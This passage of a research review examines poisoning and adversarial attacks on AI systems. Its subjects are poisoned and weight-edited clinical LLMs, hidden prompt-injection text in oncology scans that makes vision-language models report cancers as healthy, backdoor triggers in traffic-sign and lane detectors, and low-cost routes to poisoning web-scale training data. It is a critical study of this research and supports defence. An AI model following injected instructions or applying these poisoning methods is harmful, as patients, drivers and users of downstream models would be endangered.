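GPT-4 extracts the medical claims in a passage and writes each one as a triplet. A smaller language model then finds the nearest matching concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the resulting triplet, the claim passes. Negative claims need an extra step, because the graph records almost only positive relations. To check the claim that aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke, the program looks up the positive version, doesn't find it, and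 so judges the negative claim true.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / 1.722 = 85.7%

These figures look better than they are because most of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also reports that the check classified 78.1% of passages correctly, which is enough to work out the share that were harmful, h:

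harmful passages missed = (1 − 0.919) × h = 0.081h

harmless passages flagged = 0.919h × (1 / 0.803 − 1) = 0.225h

0.781 = 1 − 0.081h − 0.225h, so h ≈ 0.715

About 71.5% of the test passages were harmful. The check mistakenly flagged harmless passages amounting to 0.225 × 0.715 = 16% of the test set. Harmless passages made up only 28.5% of the set, so the check flagged about 56% of them. A program that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of 83%, almost as high as the check's.

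False alarms would be a bigger problem in a clinic than in the test, because far fewer answers are likely to be harmful. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful and the check performed as it did in the test, about 92% of its warnings would be false. Clinicians would soon ignore a warning that was usually wrong, although NYU Langone says the method could provide "robust protection for medical LLMs". The check may still be useful for choosing which answers a person should review, and a more complete graph could reduce the false alarms.

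### Poisoned clinical notes and edited weights

Hospitals often adapt an existing model to their own records, which gives an attacker another chance to interfere. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) studied this risk using BioGPT, a small open model trained on biomedical text. They fine-tuned one version on 65,000 anonymised Mayo Clinic notes about breast-cancer patients, then attacked both that version and the original.

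The poisoning attack used GPT-3.5 to write fluent answers to questions about treatment and side effects, each containing a word chosen by the attacker. After training on these answers, the models used the planted words much more often than clean models did. When asked what to prescribe for diarrhoea caused by cancer treatment, one poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, instead of the correct drug, loperamide.

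Das and colleagues call the planted word a trigger, but it appears in the model's answer rather than in the user's question. The attack is therefore closer to the slanted writing in PoisonForge than to a backdoor. They also describe the poisoned answers as extremely difficult to distinguish from clean ones by standard measures, but their results only partly support this. Fluency did not fall, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had written the training answers. But a score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.73 in the version fine-tuned on Mayo notes. A hospital might notice such a drop, but only if it had a list of correct answers.

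The second attack changed the model's weights directly, without poisoned training data. It made the answers less coherent, and the overlap score fell to 0.31. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with the same general method on four larger open models, with 6 to 8 billion weights each.

Their method relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes a subject such as "insulin", one part of the layer produces a list of numbers, the key k. A matrix of weights W then turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which influences what the model writes next. The attacker finds a value v′ that makes the false statement likely, and replaces W with

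W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys vary together. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, so "insulin" now leads to the false association. The formula uses C to limit the effect on other keys. The edit changes one layer, which holds about 1.1% of the model's weights.

Han and colleagues tested this on 1,025 medical facts. Before the edits, the models usually preferred the correct completion, such as that insulin treats high blood sugar. Afterwards, they were much more likely to give the false one (low blood sugar), even when the researchers reworded the prompt. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change. In another test, the researchers wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the edited Llama-3 8B answered differently from the unedited model 36% of the time. Some of the unedited model's answers may have been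 wrong, so this figure is not an error rate.

The edited models give the same kind of bad advice as the poisoned ones, but an attacker who edits weights must have a copy of the model and get others to download the altered version. Han and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the official weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would expose an edited copy but not a poisoned model, because a poisoned model's official weights already contain the fault.

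They also report that editing worked better than data poisoning on every measure they compared. To simulate poisoning, they fine-tuned one part of the model on the false statement itself. Editing is therefore the more precise tool for someone who already has the weights, but the comparison doesn't measure how well either attack would work for an outsider.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

The simplest attack on a diagnostic image classifier is label flipping. Suppose p(x) is the true probability that scan x shows disease, and an attacker relabels a share ε of the diseased scans as healthy, at random. A model that fits this data perfectly learns the probability

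q(x) = (1 − ε) × p(x)

If the model reports disease whenever q(x) is above 0.5, it misses the scans for which p(x) lies between 0.5 and 0.5 / (1 − ε). When ε is 10%, the upper limit is 0.56, so only the most doubtful cases change. When ε is 40%, the limit rises to 0.83 and the model misses many fairly clear cases. The developer would see this as a general loss of accuracy if the test scans were labelled correctly.

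A backdoor concentrates the wrong labels on scans with a particular mark. The share of wrong labels among those scans, ε, is close to 100%, so the model learns to classify any scan with the mark as healthy. Anyone who adds the mark to a later scan can then hide a tumour. An attacker who reverses the labels can make the model report a tumour that isn't there. Like other triggers, the mark must be rare in clean data, which rules out common markings such as the L or R that marks the side of the body.

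*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies. For poisoning attacks on convolutional networks, the usual design for reading scans, it reports success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images in datasets of 10,000 to 1 million. For vision transformers, a newer design, it reports 65% to 85% with 200 to 400 poisoned images.

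The review applies these figures to radiology and pathology, but most of the tests used CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday pictures. Some used medical images, but the ranges combine both kinds of test. Results could differ for medical scans because the signs of disease may be faint and hospitals process images before giving them to a model. The figures make an attack on a chest X-ray classifier plausible, but they don't measure one.

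### The scenario of missed cancers

The review by Abtahi and colleagues opens with a hypothetical radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a million others. Investigators find the cause years later, after patients have suffered delayed diagnoses. The review then describes eight more detailed scenarios, including poisoned records for organ transplants and hundreds of fake patients who recite scripted symptoms to an automated note-taker.

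The review rates its confidence in each of its eight scenarios. None is rated "high", which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. Five are rated "medium", which means that the support comes from related fields, and three are rated "low". The abstract is worded less carefully, stating that studies "demonstrate" that attackers can compromise health care AI systems with as few as 100 to 500 poisoned samples.

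The number of images in the opening scenario is also doubtful, because it comes from experiments with rare triggers and a demographic group is not a rare trigger. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 scans of early lung cancer from the group and the insider adds 250 more, all labelled healthy. Then ε is 250 / 1,250, or 20%, and by the formula above the model would miss cases where the true probability of cancer is between 50% and 62.5%. Some patients would be harmed, but the model would still find the clearer cancers. An insider who designed the images more cleverly might make the model miss more cancers, though the backdoor results don't show that 250 images would be enough.

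Abtahi and colleagues also estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. The figures are the researchers' judgement, and nobody has measured how long a real attack went unnoticed. An earlier version of the review, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), described the same range as "observed", but the published version calls it an estimate.

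The review is more convincing about access. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators routinely add data, so an insider would not need to break into any system. Privacy law can also make it harder to compare records across patients and hospitals, which might reveal a pattern of planted cases. Abtahi and colleagues describe these legal limits as practical obstacles that hospitals could overcome, since the law does allow some security monitoring.

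### Instructions hidden in medical images

An attacker can also use a mark on a scan against a model that nobody has poisoned. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using general-purpose models that accept both images and text. The mark consists of written instructions, which any model that can read them may follow, whereas a backdoor's mark works only because the training data gave it a meaning.

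The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see, with three images of each of six kinds: CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and microscope slides of tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. For instructions placed in images, they also tried faint and tiny lettering that a person would probably overlook.

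| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues count the rise in missed cancers as the attack success rate, which comes to 67% for GPT-4o.

The attack worked on all six kinds of image, with average success rates from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for tissue slides. Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering failed on Claude 3 Opus, which missed only 14% of the cancers, compared with 69% when the lettering was easy to read. An instruction that is hard for people to see may therefore also be hard for some models to read.

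The researchers tried two defences, separately and together. They instructed the model to behave ethically, and they had a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instruction reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

These were general models from 2024, and they missed between a sixth and two fifths of obvious cancers even without an attack, so no hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. Newer models may respond differently. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment tested whether an instruction could hide a finding but not whether it could create one. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) have since extended this research to surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

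The attacker only needs a chance to alter an image or request before it reaches the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that images often reach a hospital from outside clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc, and that a malicious browser extension could change a request.

### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

The number of patients an attack harms depends on more than its success rate in a test. Roughly,

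patients harmed = cases the attack reaches × attack success rate × share of errors that nobody catches × share of uncaught errors that cause harm

The experiments in this section mainly estimate the second factor. The reviewers in the study by Alber and colleagues knew they were looking for harmful text. Das and colleagues counted planted words, and Han and colleagues measured how likely the models were to complete a sentence falsely. None of the experiments gave a compromised model to working clinicians and recorded what they did with its advice.

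Clinicians probably catch some kinds of error more often than others. An oncologist would question mesna as a treatment for diarrhoea, but a patient who asked a chatbot might not. A missed tumour is harder to notice because the report contains nothing odd. The miss may do little damage if a radiologist reads every scan independently, but it could delay a diagnosis by months if the hospital uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, or at all. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions, while Han and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may not have time. A trial could measure how many errors clinicians catch by giving them simulated cases with a mixture of sound and manipulated advice, and comparing their decisions with those of clinicians who had no model.

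The experiments also can't show whether anyone has poisoned a medical model in practice. The researchers carried out all the attacks themselves, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. A successful attack might look like ordinary error or an existing health disparity, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. Likewise, a model that misses cancers in one group of patients has not necessarily been sabotaged, since unrepresentative training data could produce the same pattern.

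## Laboratory and road tests on driving perception

A driving system can act on a mistake within a second or so, whereas a clinician usually sees a diagnostic model's mistake before it affects a patient. The car's perception software finds signs, lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, often with the help of distance measurements from lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional design, in which separate modules then plan a path and control the car. Some newer systems use a single network for all these tasks, or add a language model that reasons about the scene.

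Suppose an annotator labels pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs, and a developer trains a perception model on them. Months later, a car using the model approaches a stop sign with such a sticker. The perception module outputs a box around the sign and the label "speed limit". The planning module uses that label, so it doesn't plan a stop, and the control module keeps the car moving through the junction. If the perception module instead reports a stop sign where there is none, the car brakes, perhaps with another vehicle close behind. Lane errors affect steering, because the perception module outputs each lane boundary as a list of points and the planning module aims between the boundaries. If the points bend the wrong way, the car turns with them.

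### A sticker on a stop sign

The sticker example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and trained a detector to sort them into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They planted the backdoor with marked copies of training pictures and tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Sticker | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
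|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changed for two of the three stickers, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models would pass a developer's tests. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, so a developer who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem.

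A sticker can confuse an unpoisoned model too. In a second version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong answer. It reduced the unpoisoned model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the poisoned model's to 1.3%. In a much smaller physical test, the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

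They also tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. They kept the layers of the poisoned model that extract visual features and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. With the sticker present, the retrained model was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for an unpoisoned model retrained the same way. The abstract reports a 25% drop, which appears to come from a stronger version of the attack that is partly model poisoning, because the researchers also multiplied some of the weights by 20.

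*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes poisoning sign-recognition data without a trigger. This reduced accuracy overall, which a car maker would probably notice in testing. The researchers then recovered correct predictions by changing the training procedure.

### Traffic cones and mud as triggers

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted wrong lane boundaries in the training data, because lane detection has no classes to swap. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, in a particular position beside the lane, an arrangement they did not find in common driving datasets. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training pictures (0.6% to 2.8%) and bent the labelled boundary to the left.

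The researchers measured the angle between the direction the vehicle should take and the direction the model's output implied. With the cones in view, four unpoisoned models were off by 0.8° to 3.1° on average. Models trained with 20 poisoned pictures were off by 15.8° to 24.6°, and those trained with 100 were off by 20.8° to 25.4°. Twenty pictures, the smallest number tested, thus produced most of the effect. An uncorrected error of 23° would carry a vehicle 3.9 metres sideways over 10 metres of travel (10 × sin 23°), or about the width of a lane.

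Anyone who looked closely at these pictures would notice the wrong labels. Han and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the attack that exploits the way models shrink photographs before using them. At full size, a poisoned picture shows a right turn without cones, and its labels are correct. Once shrunk, it shows a left turn with cones, but the labels still describe a right turn. Models trained on such pictures were off by 21° to 35° when the cones were present.

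The researchers also ran the attack on a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on a road. The smaller vehicle misclassified a right turn as a left turn and hit roadside trees. The road results are example images and videos, so they show that the attack can work on a moving vehicle but not how often it would.

Cones in a fixed arrangement look different from each approach angle. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a shapeless trigger pattern that many kinds of mud spot on the road or lens could match. They report success rates about 25 percentage points higher on average than earlier methods. A trigger that matches more kinds of mud is also more likely to go off by accident, which could expose the backdoor during testing.

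In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the poisoned pictures look more natural. They used an image generator to add mud or a cone to a road scene, at the spot where changes most affected a lane-detection model. The attacks made lanes disappear, shifted them sideways by 60 pixels or rotated them by 9°. Poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set, several times the share Han and colleagues used.

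With mud as the trigger, average success rates for the four models ranged from 66% to 76% on a dataset of complex urban scenes and from 81% to 95% on a motorway dataset. These rates were 4 to 30 percentage points higher than those with a plain white square in the corner of the picture. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about 3 points.

For the physical test, Liao and colleagues placed real cones on closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The sideways-shift attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 74% for the same model and attack in the digital test with mud. They attribute the gap to not having trained the model on pictures from those roads. Simulated rain, blur and obstruction reduced the rate further, to between 45% and 49%. These drops, which the researchers call slight, are between a seventh and a fifth of the 57% rate.

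### Ink that appears under ultraviolet light

A sticker or cone affects every passing car until someone removes it. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow, so the attacker can choose when to activate the trigger. The trigger was a red heart on the upper half of a sign, chosen because it resembles ordinary graffiti. In this scenario, the attacker fully controls training and uploads the finished model for others to download, which is far more access than a dishonest annotator would have.

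The researchers planted three behaviours: overlooking a sign, reading a blank sign as a stop sign, and misreading one sign as another. They tested them on two object detectors and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which can describe a sign and recommend an action. For the physical test, they took 104 photographs with a phone, with the camera and lamp 5 metres from the sign. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%, and the detectors' accuracy on clean signs fell by an average of 0.14 points.

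The researchers held the light at 1,000 lux, which is dim for outdoors. At 3,000 lux, success fell to between 84% and 90% in the three models tested. Ordinary daylight exceeds 10,000 lux, so the attack may be practical mainly at dusk, at night or in deep shade. They also report success rates of 91% to 96% in sunny weather, which are hard to reconcile with the light-level results unless the sign was shaded.

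Success also dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues reply that a driving system makes its decision only after it has come close enough to recognise the sign. That isn't obviously true of a stop sign. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, that comes to about 32 metres. The car would have to recognise the sign before the backdoor became reliable.

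The researchers tested two defences. JPEG compression discards fine detail and can destroy a trigger made of tiny pixel changes, but the heart is large, and the attack's success rate stayed above 96%. STRIP overlays each input with other pictures and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant. It reduced the success rate by only 2.9 points on average, partly because the overlaid pictures often covered the trigger or changed the model's prediction. Both defences work on the images, so these results don't show whether clean retraining would remove the backdoor.

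### Altered signs and unpoisoned models

An attacker can also fool a driving system without influencing its training. The attacker usually takes an openly available sign detector, computes a pattern that makes it fail, and prints the pattern in the hope that it also works on the detector in a real car. The pattern may hide a sign, cause the detector to misclassify it, or make the detector report a sign that isn't there.

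*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested one of the older methods on a real 35 mph sign, with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary models each classified photographs taken from four distances and were right in 6 of 16 cases. After training designed to make the models more robust, they were right in 12. The result is promising, but the test was very small, all the photographs were taken from within 5 metres, and the attacker did not adapt the pattern to the improved models.

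BadNets made a model classify stop signs carrying a trigger as speed signs, a change that is hard for this kind of attacker to produce. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found it the most difficult of the changes it attempted, probably because the two signs look so different. A poisoner doesn't need the signs to look alike, since the training labels link the trigger to the wrong class.

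Making a detector report a sign that isn't there gives the attacker more freedom over where to put the pattern. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti but are detected as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The attack succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across different distances, angles and lighting.

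Driving systems that use language models have another kind of input to attack. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to predict where a car would go from a written description of the surrounding traffic. Altering a single value in the description, such as a neighbouring car's sideways speed, raised the error in predicted positions by 29% and lowered a score for predicting lane changes by 12%. A version trained to explain its reasoning was less affected. To make such a change, an attacker would have to corrupt a sensor or the messages that vehicles exchange, which is harder than putting up a sign.

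A vision-language model might follow instructions written on a road sign, as the oncology models followed instructions hidden in scans. Chung and colleagues (2024) put misleading text into images given to driving models, but Yuan and colleagues classify this as a digital attack that isn't feasible on a real road. The test is therefore weaker evidence about roadside instructions than one using photographs of a real sign would be.

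### What each attacker needs, and what might stop them

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a passer-by would see | Closest test to real driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker backdoor | Control of the training data, then a sticker | A Post-it note on a sign | One photograph |
| Cone backdoor | Under 3% of the training pictures, then two cones | One upright cone and one fallen one | Two vehicles in a car park and on a road |
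| Naturalistic mud or cone backdoor | 10% of the training pictures and knowledge of the model, then mud or a cone | A muddy patch or a cone | 100 photographs on closed roads |
| Fluorescent-ink backdoor | Control of all the training, ink on a sign and an ultraviolet lamp | Nothing, then a glowing heart | 104 photographs |
| Printed patch on a sign | An open model to design the pattern on, and access to the sign | Bars or odd patterns on the sign | Four commercial car models |
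| Picture that a model reads as a sign | An open model and somewhere to display the picture | A logo or graffiti | Two commercial systems |

Han and colleagues argue that evasion attacks on lane detection are impractical because the altered objects look strange and a pattern that works on one road may fail on another. A backdoor lets the attacker choose an inconspicuous object. The natural-looking pictures in Ma and colleagues' study weaken the claim that altered objects look strange, at least for signs. The argument also omits the difficulty of getting poison into the training data, which is probably the harder step.

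Robust training helped against the printed bars, but retraining on clean data has had mixed results against backdoors. The Swedish sign model kept part of its backdoor, although the developer in that scenario retrained only the final layers. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 passes, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Gu and colleagues had predicted that backdoors would remain a problem even if evasion attacks were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

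Poisoned pictures are difficult to detect by inspection when the trigger is an ordinary object. Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned pictures, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system, in which altered speed-limit signs misled a production car's sign reader in real driving conditions. For several years afterwards, researchers who tested commercial cars each used only one car model.

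Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the best-selling brands in the US against patches meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs. They first reproduced three published attacks on academic models, with success rates about as high as those in the original papers (for example, 60.5% against 63.5%). A failure on a commercial car was therefore unlikely to come from a badly made patch.

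Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Since 2/30 is 6.67%, the two combinations that worked must have worked every time. The attacks therefore rarely carried over from academic studies to commercial cars, but the overall rate understates the risk to a driver whose car has one of those two weaknesses.

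Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to memory. Once these commercial systems recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could recognise the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are n such moments and the attack has an independent chance p of working at each,

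success of a hiding attack = pⁿ

success of a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works on 90% of single images succeeds in only 35% of approaches, while a false sign that works on 10% of single images succeeds in 65%. Successive images resemble one another, so the moments aren't independent in practice and the real gap may be smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

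Ma and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, then tested false signs on two commercial systems from leading brands and succeeded 97% of the time. The memory explanation predicts this result, but they had also changed how they designed the pictures. They fault the older methods for relying too heavily on quirks of the model used to create the pictures. The two commercial studies differ in both the attacker's aim and the method, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference in results.

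Both studies tested whether a car recognised a sign, but not whether it braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

### From a misread picture to a crash

Memory would also affect a backdoor attack. If a car recognises and remembers a stop sign at 30 metres, a fluorescent trigger that becomes reliable at 20 metres would be too late to hide it. Memory would instead help the version of the attack that makes the car mistake a blank sign for a stop sign. The BadNets sticker would have to work on nearly every image during the approach, so its success rate of 90% to 94% on single pictures may overstate the danger. None of the backdoor studies measured success over a whole approach to a sign.

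A second sensor can catch some errors. Lidar can detect a tree in the car's path even when the camera model has put the lane in the wrong place, but it can't read the speed limit printed on a sign. Li and colleagues' simulations give some indication of how independently the two sensors fail, although they involve weather rather than attacks. In a scene where a pedestrian suddenly crosses the road, snow reduced a camera detector's score from 0.883 to 0.072 and left a lidar detector's at 0.621. Fog reduced the camera detector's score to 0.285 and the lidar detector's to 0.254.

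A detailed map may already show a stop sign or the course of a lane, so the car can check its camera data against the map. This helps less with temporary signs and roadworks, where there is good reason to rely on the cameras over the map. In many commercial cars, a human driver is also supposed to watch the road and may overrule the system if there is time.

A poisoner's largest obstacle is probably the car maker's control of its training data. Each backdoor study assumes a gap in that control, such as a dishonest labelling company, outsourced training or a model downloaded from a public site. Han and colleagues note that developers commonly pay outside companies to label their data, so a dishonest labelling company is a realistic assumption. A maker that trains its own models and checks a sample of the labels would be harder to attack, though the pictures that change when shrunk could pass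 such a check.

This control also explains why the evidence from commercial cars covers only altered signs. Any researcher can buy a car and hold a printed pattern in front of it, but an outsider can't retrain the car's software on poisoned data. A car maker could run the missing poisoning test by training a model on a poisoned copy of its data, installing it in a complete car and driving the car past the trigger on a closed track.

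## Evidence from the open web, reported incidents and surveys

The poisoning experiments described so far start with poison already in the training data, but an outside attacker first has to get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that a vast body of research assumed that attackers could do this, and measured how hard it is.

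### Expired web addresses

Many image datasets used for training contain only web addresses and captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each developer downloads them from the original sites. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy an expired name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

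A study of ten image datasets found that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 40,000 or 75,000 images. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The attack works only if people still download the pictures afresh, so the researchers bought six expired domains for each collection and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures under their control, which excluded ordinary web crawlers. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

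A buyer of expired domains controls the pictures but not the captions. To test whether that is enough to poison a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the collection) and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, a safety filter flagged a chosen picture as obscene in more than 90% of attempts.

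The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains that had changed owner and whose pictures had changed since the list came out. In a collection of 3.3 million pictures they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who served an advertisement in place of every picture. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains there that hosted at least one changed picture. This is direct evidence, but it covers only one kind of attack, up to August 2022.

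Six of the ten collections have since published digital fingerprints of their pictures, so developers who check them can reject any that have changed.

### The timing of Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But developers train on twice-monthly snapshots of the encyclopedia rather than the live pages. Each snapshot takes nearly a day to produce and copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article. An edit made shortly beforehand stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

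"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing them shortly before they were copied into a snapshot of the site. The estimate combines figures on the timing of snapshots and corrections. An attacker could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of the corrections studied took more than an hour. For the other languages examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

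The researchers made no edits, so they didn't test how Wikipedia's editors would respond to an attack on this scale. They expect blocked accounts and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining collection, according to Graf and colleagues, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the documents. In a web-scale collection, that is still more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments.

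### Comments under web pages

Graf and colleagues studied poisoning through comments posted on other people's web pages, which doesn't depend on any particular website. They searched 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl for comment sections. They then simulated the attack on stored copies, replacing real comments with poisoned text that averaged 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3.

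chance of inclusion = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The last factor combines three filters, which makes it possible to follow 100,000 crawled pages through the process:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
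| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| Tests for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters rejected pages mostly for reasons other than the poison. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned copies, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The software scores a page as a whole, so a short comment under a good article usually passes if the article does. For the same reason, rewording the comments over several rounds with GPT-4.1 didn't significantly increase how often they passed.

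The first factor is probably too high. It includes all pages where the researchers detected comments, but on many of those a visitor needs an account, or a moderator or spam filter would stop the post. In a separate breakdown, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. The 372,883 pages outnumber the whole main sample, so the breakdown must cover a different set of pages, and the 23% is only a rough guide. If an attacker could use only pages that don't require an account, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%.

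An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data at a rate of 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of those pages have no comment section, though, so an attacker would skip them. Among pages with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 accepted comments would put 250 in the data.

But 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. At 37.5 words each, the comments come to perhaps 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65.3% of comments favouring one company over another kept their claim, but only 1.2% of the gibberish attacks survived. In comments designed to unlock harmful answers, the trigger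 survived 6.7% of the time. Rewriting would therefore destroy most attempts to plant the kind of backdoor that took 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, but it would leave much of the ordinary propaganda.

Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. That would hold only if an attacker posted on every crawled page that has comments.

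### Why advertisements don't work

Paying an advertising network to show the same text on thousands of sites would probably not get that text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty containers. A program in the visitor's browser fills such a slot when the page opens, but Common Crawl stores the page without running that program.

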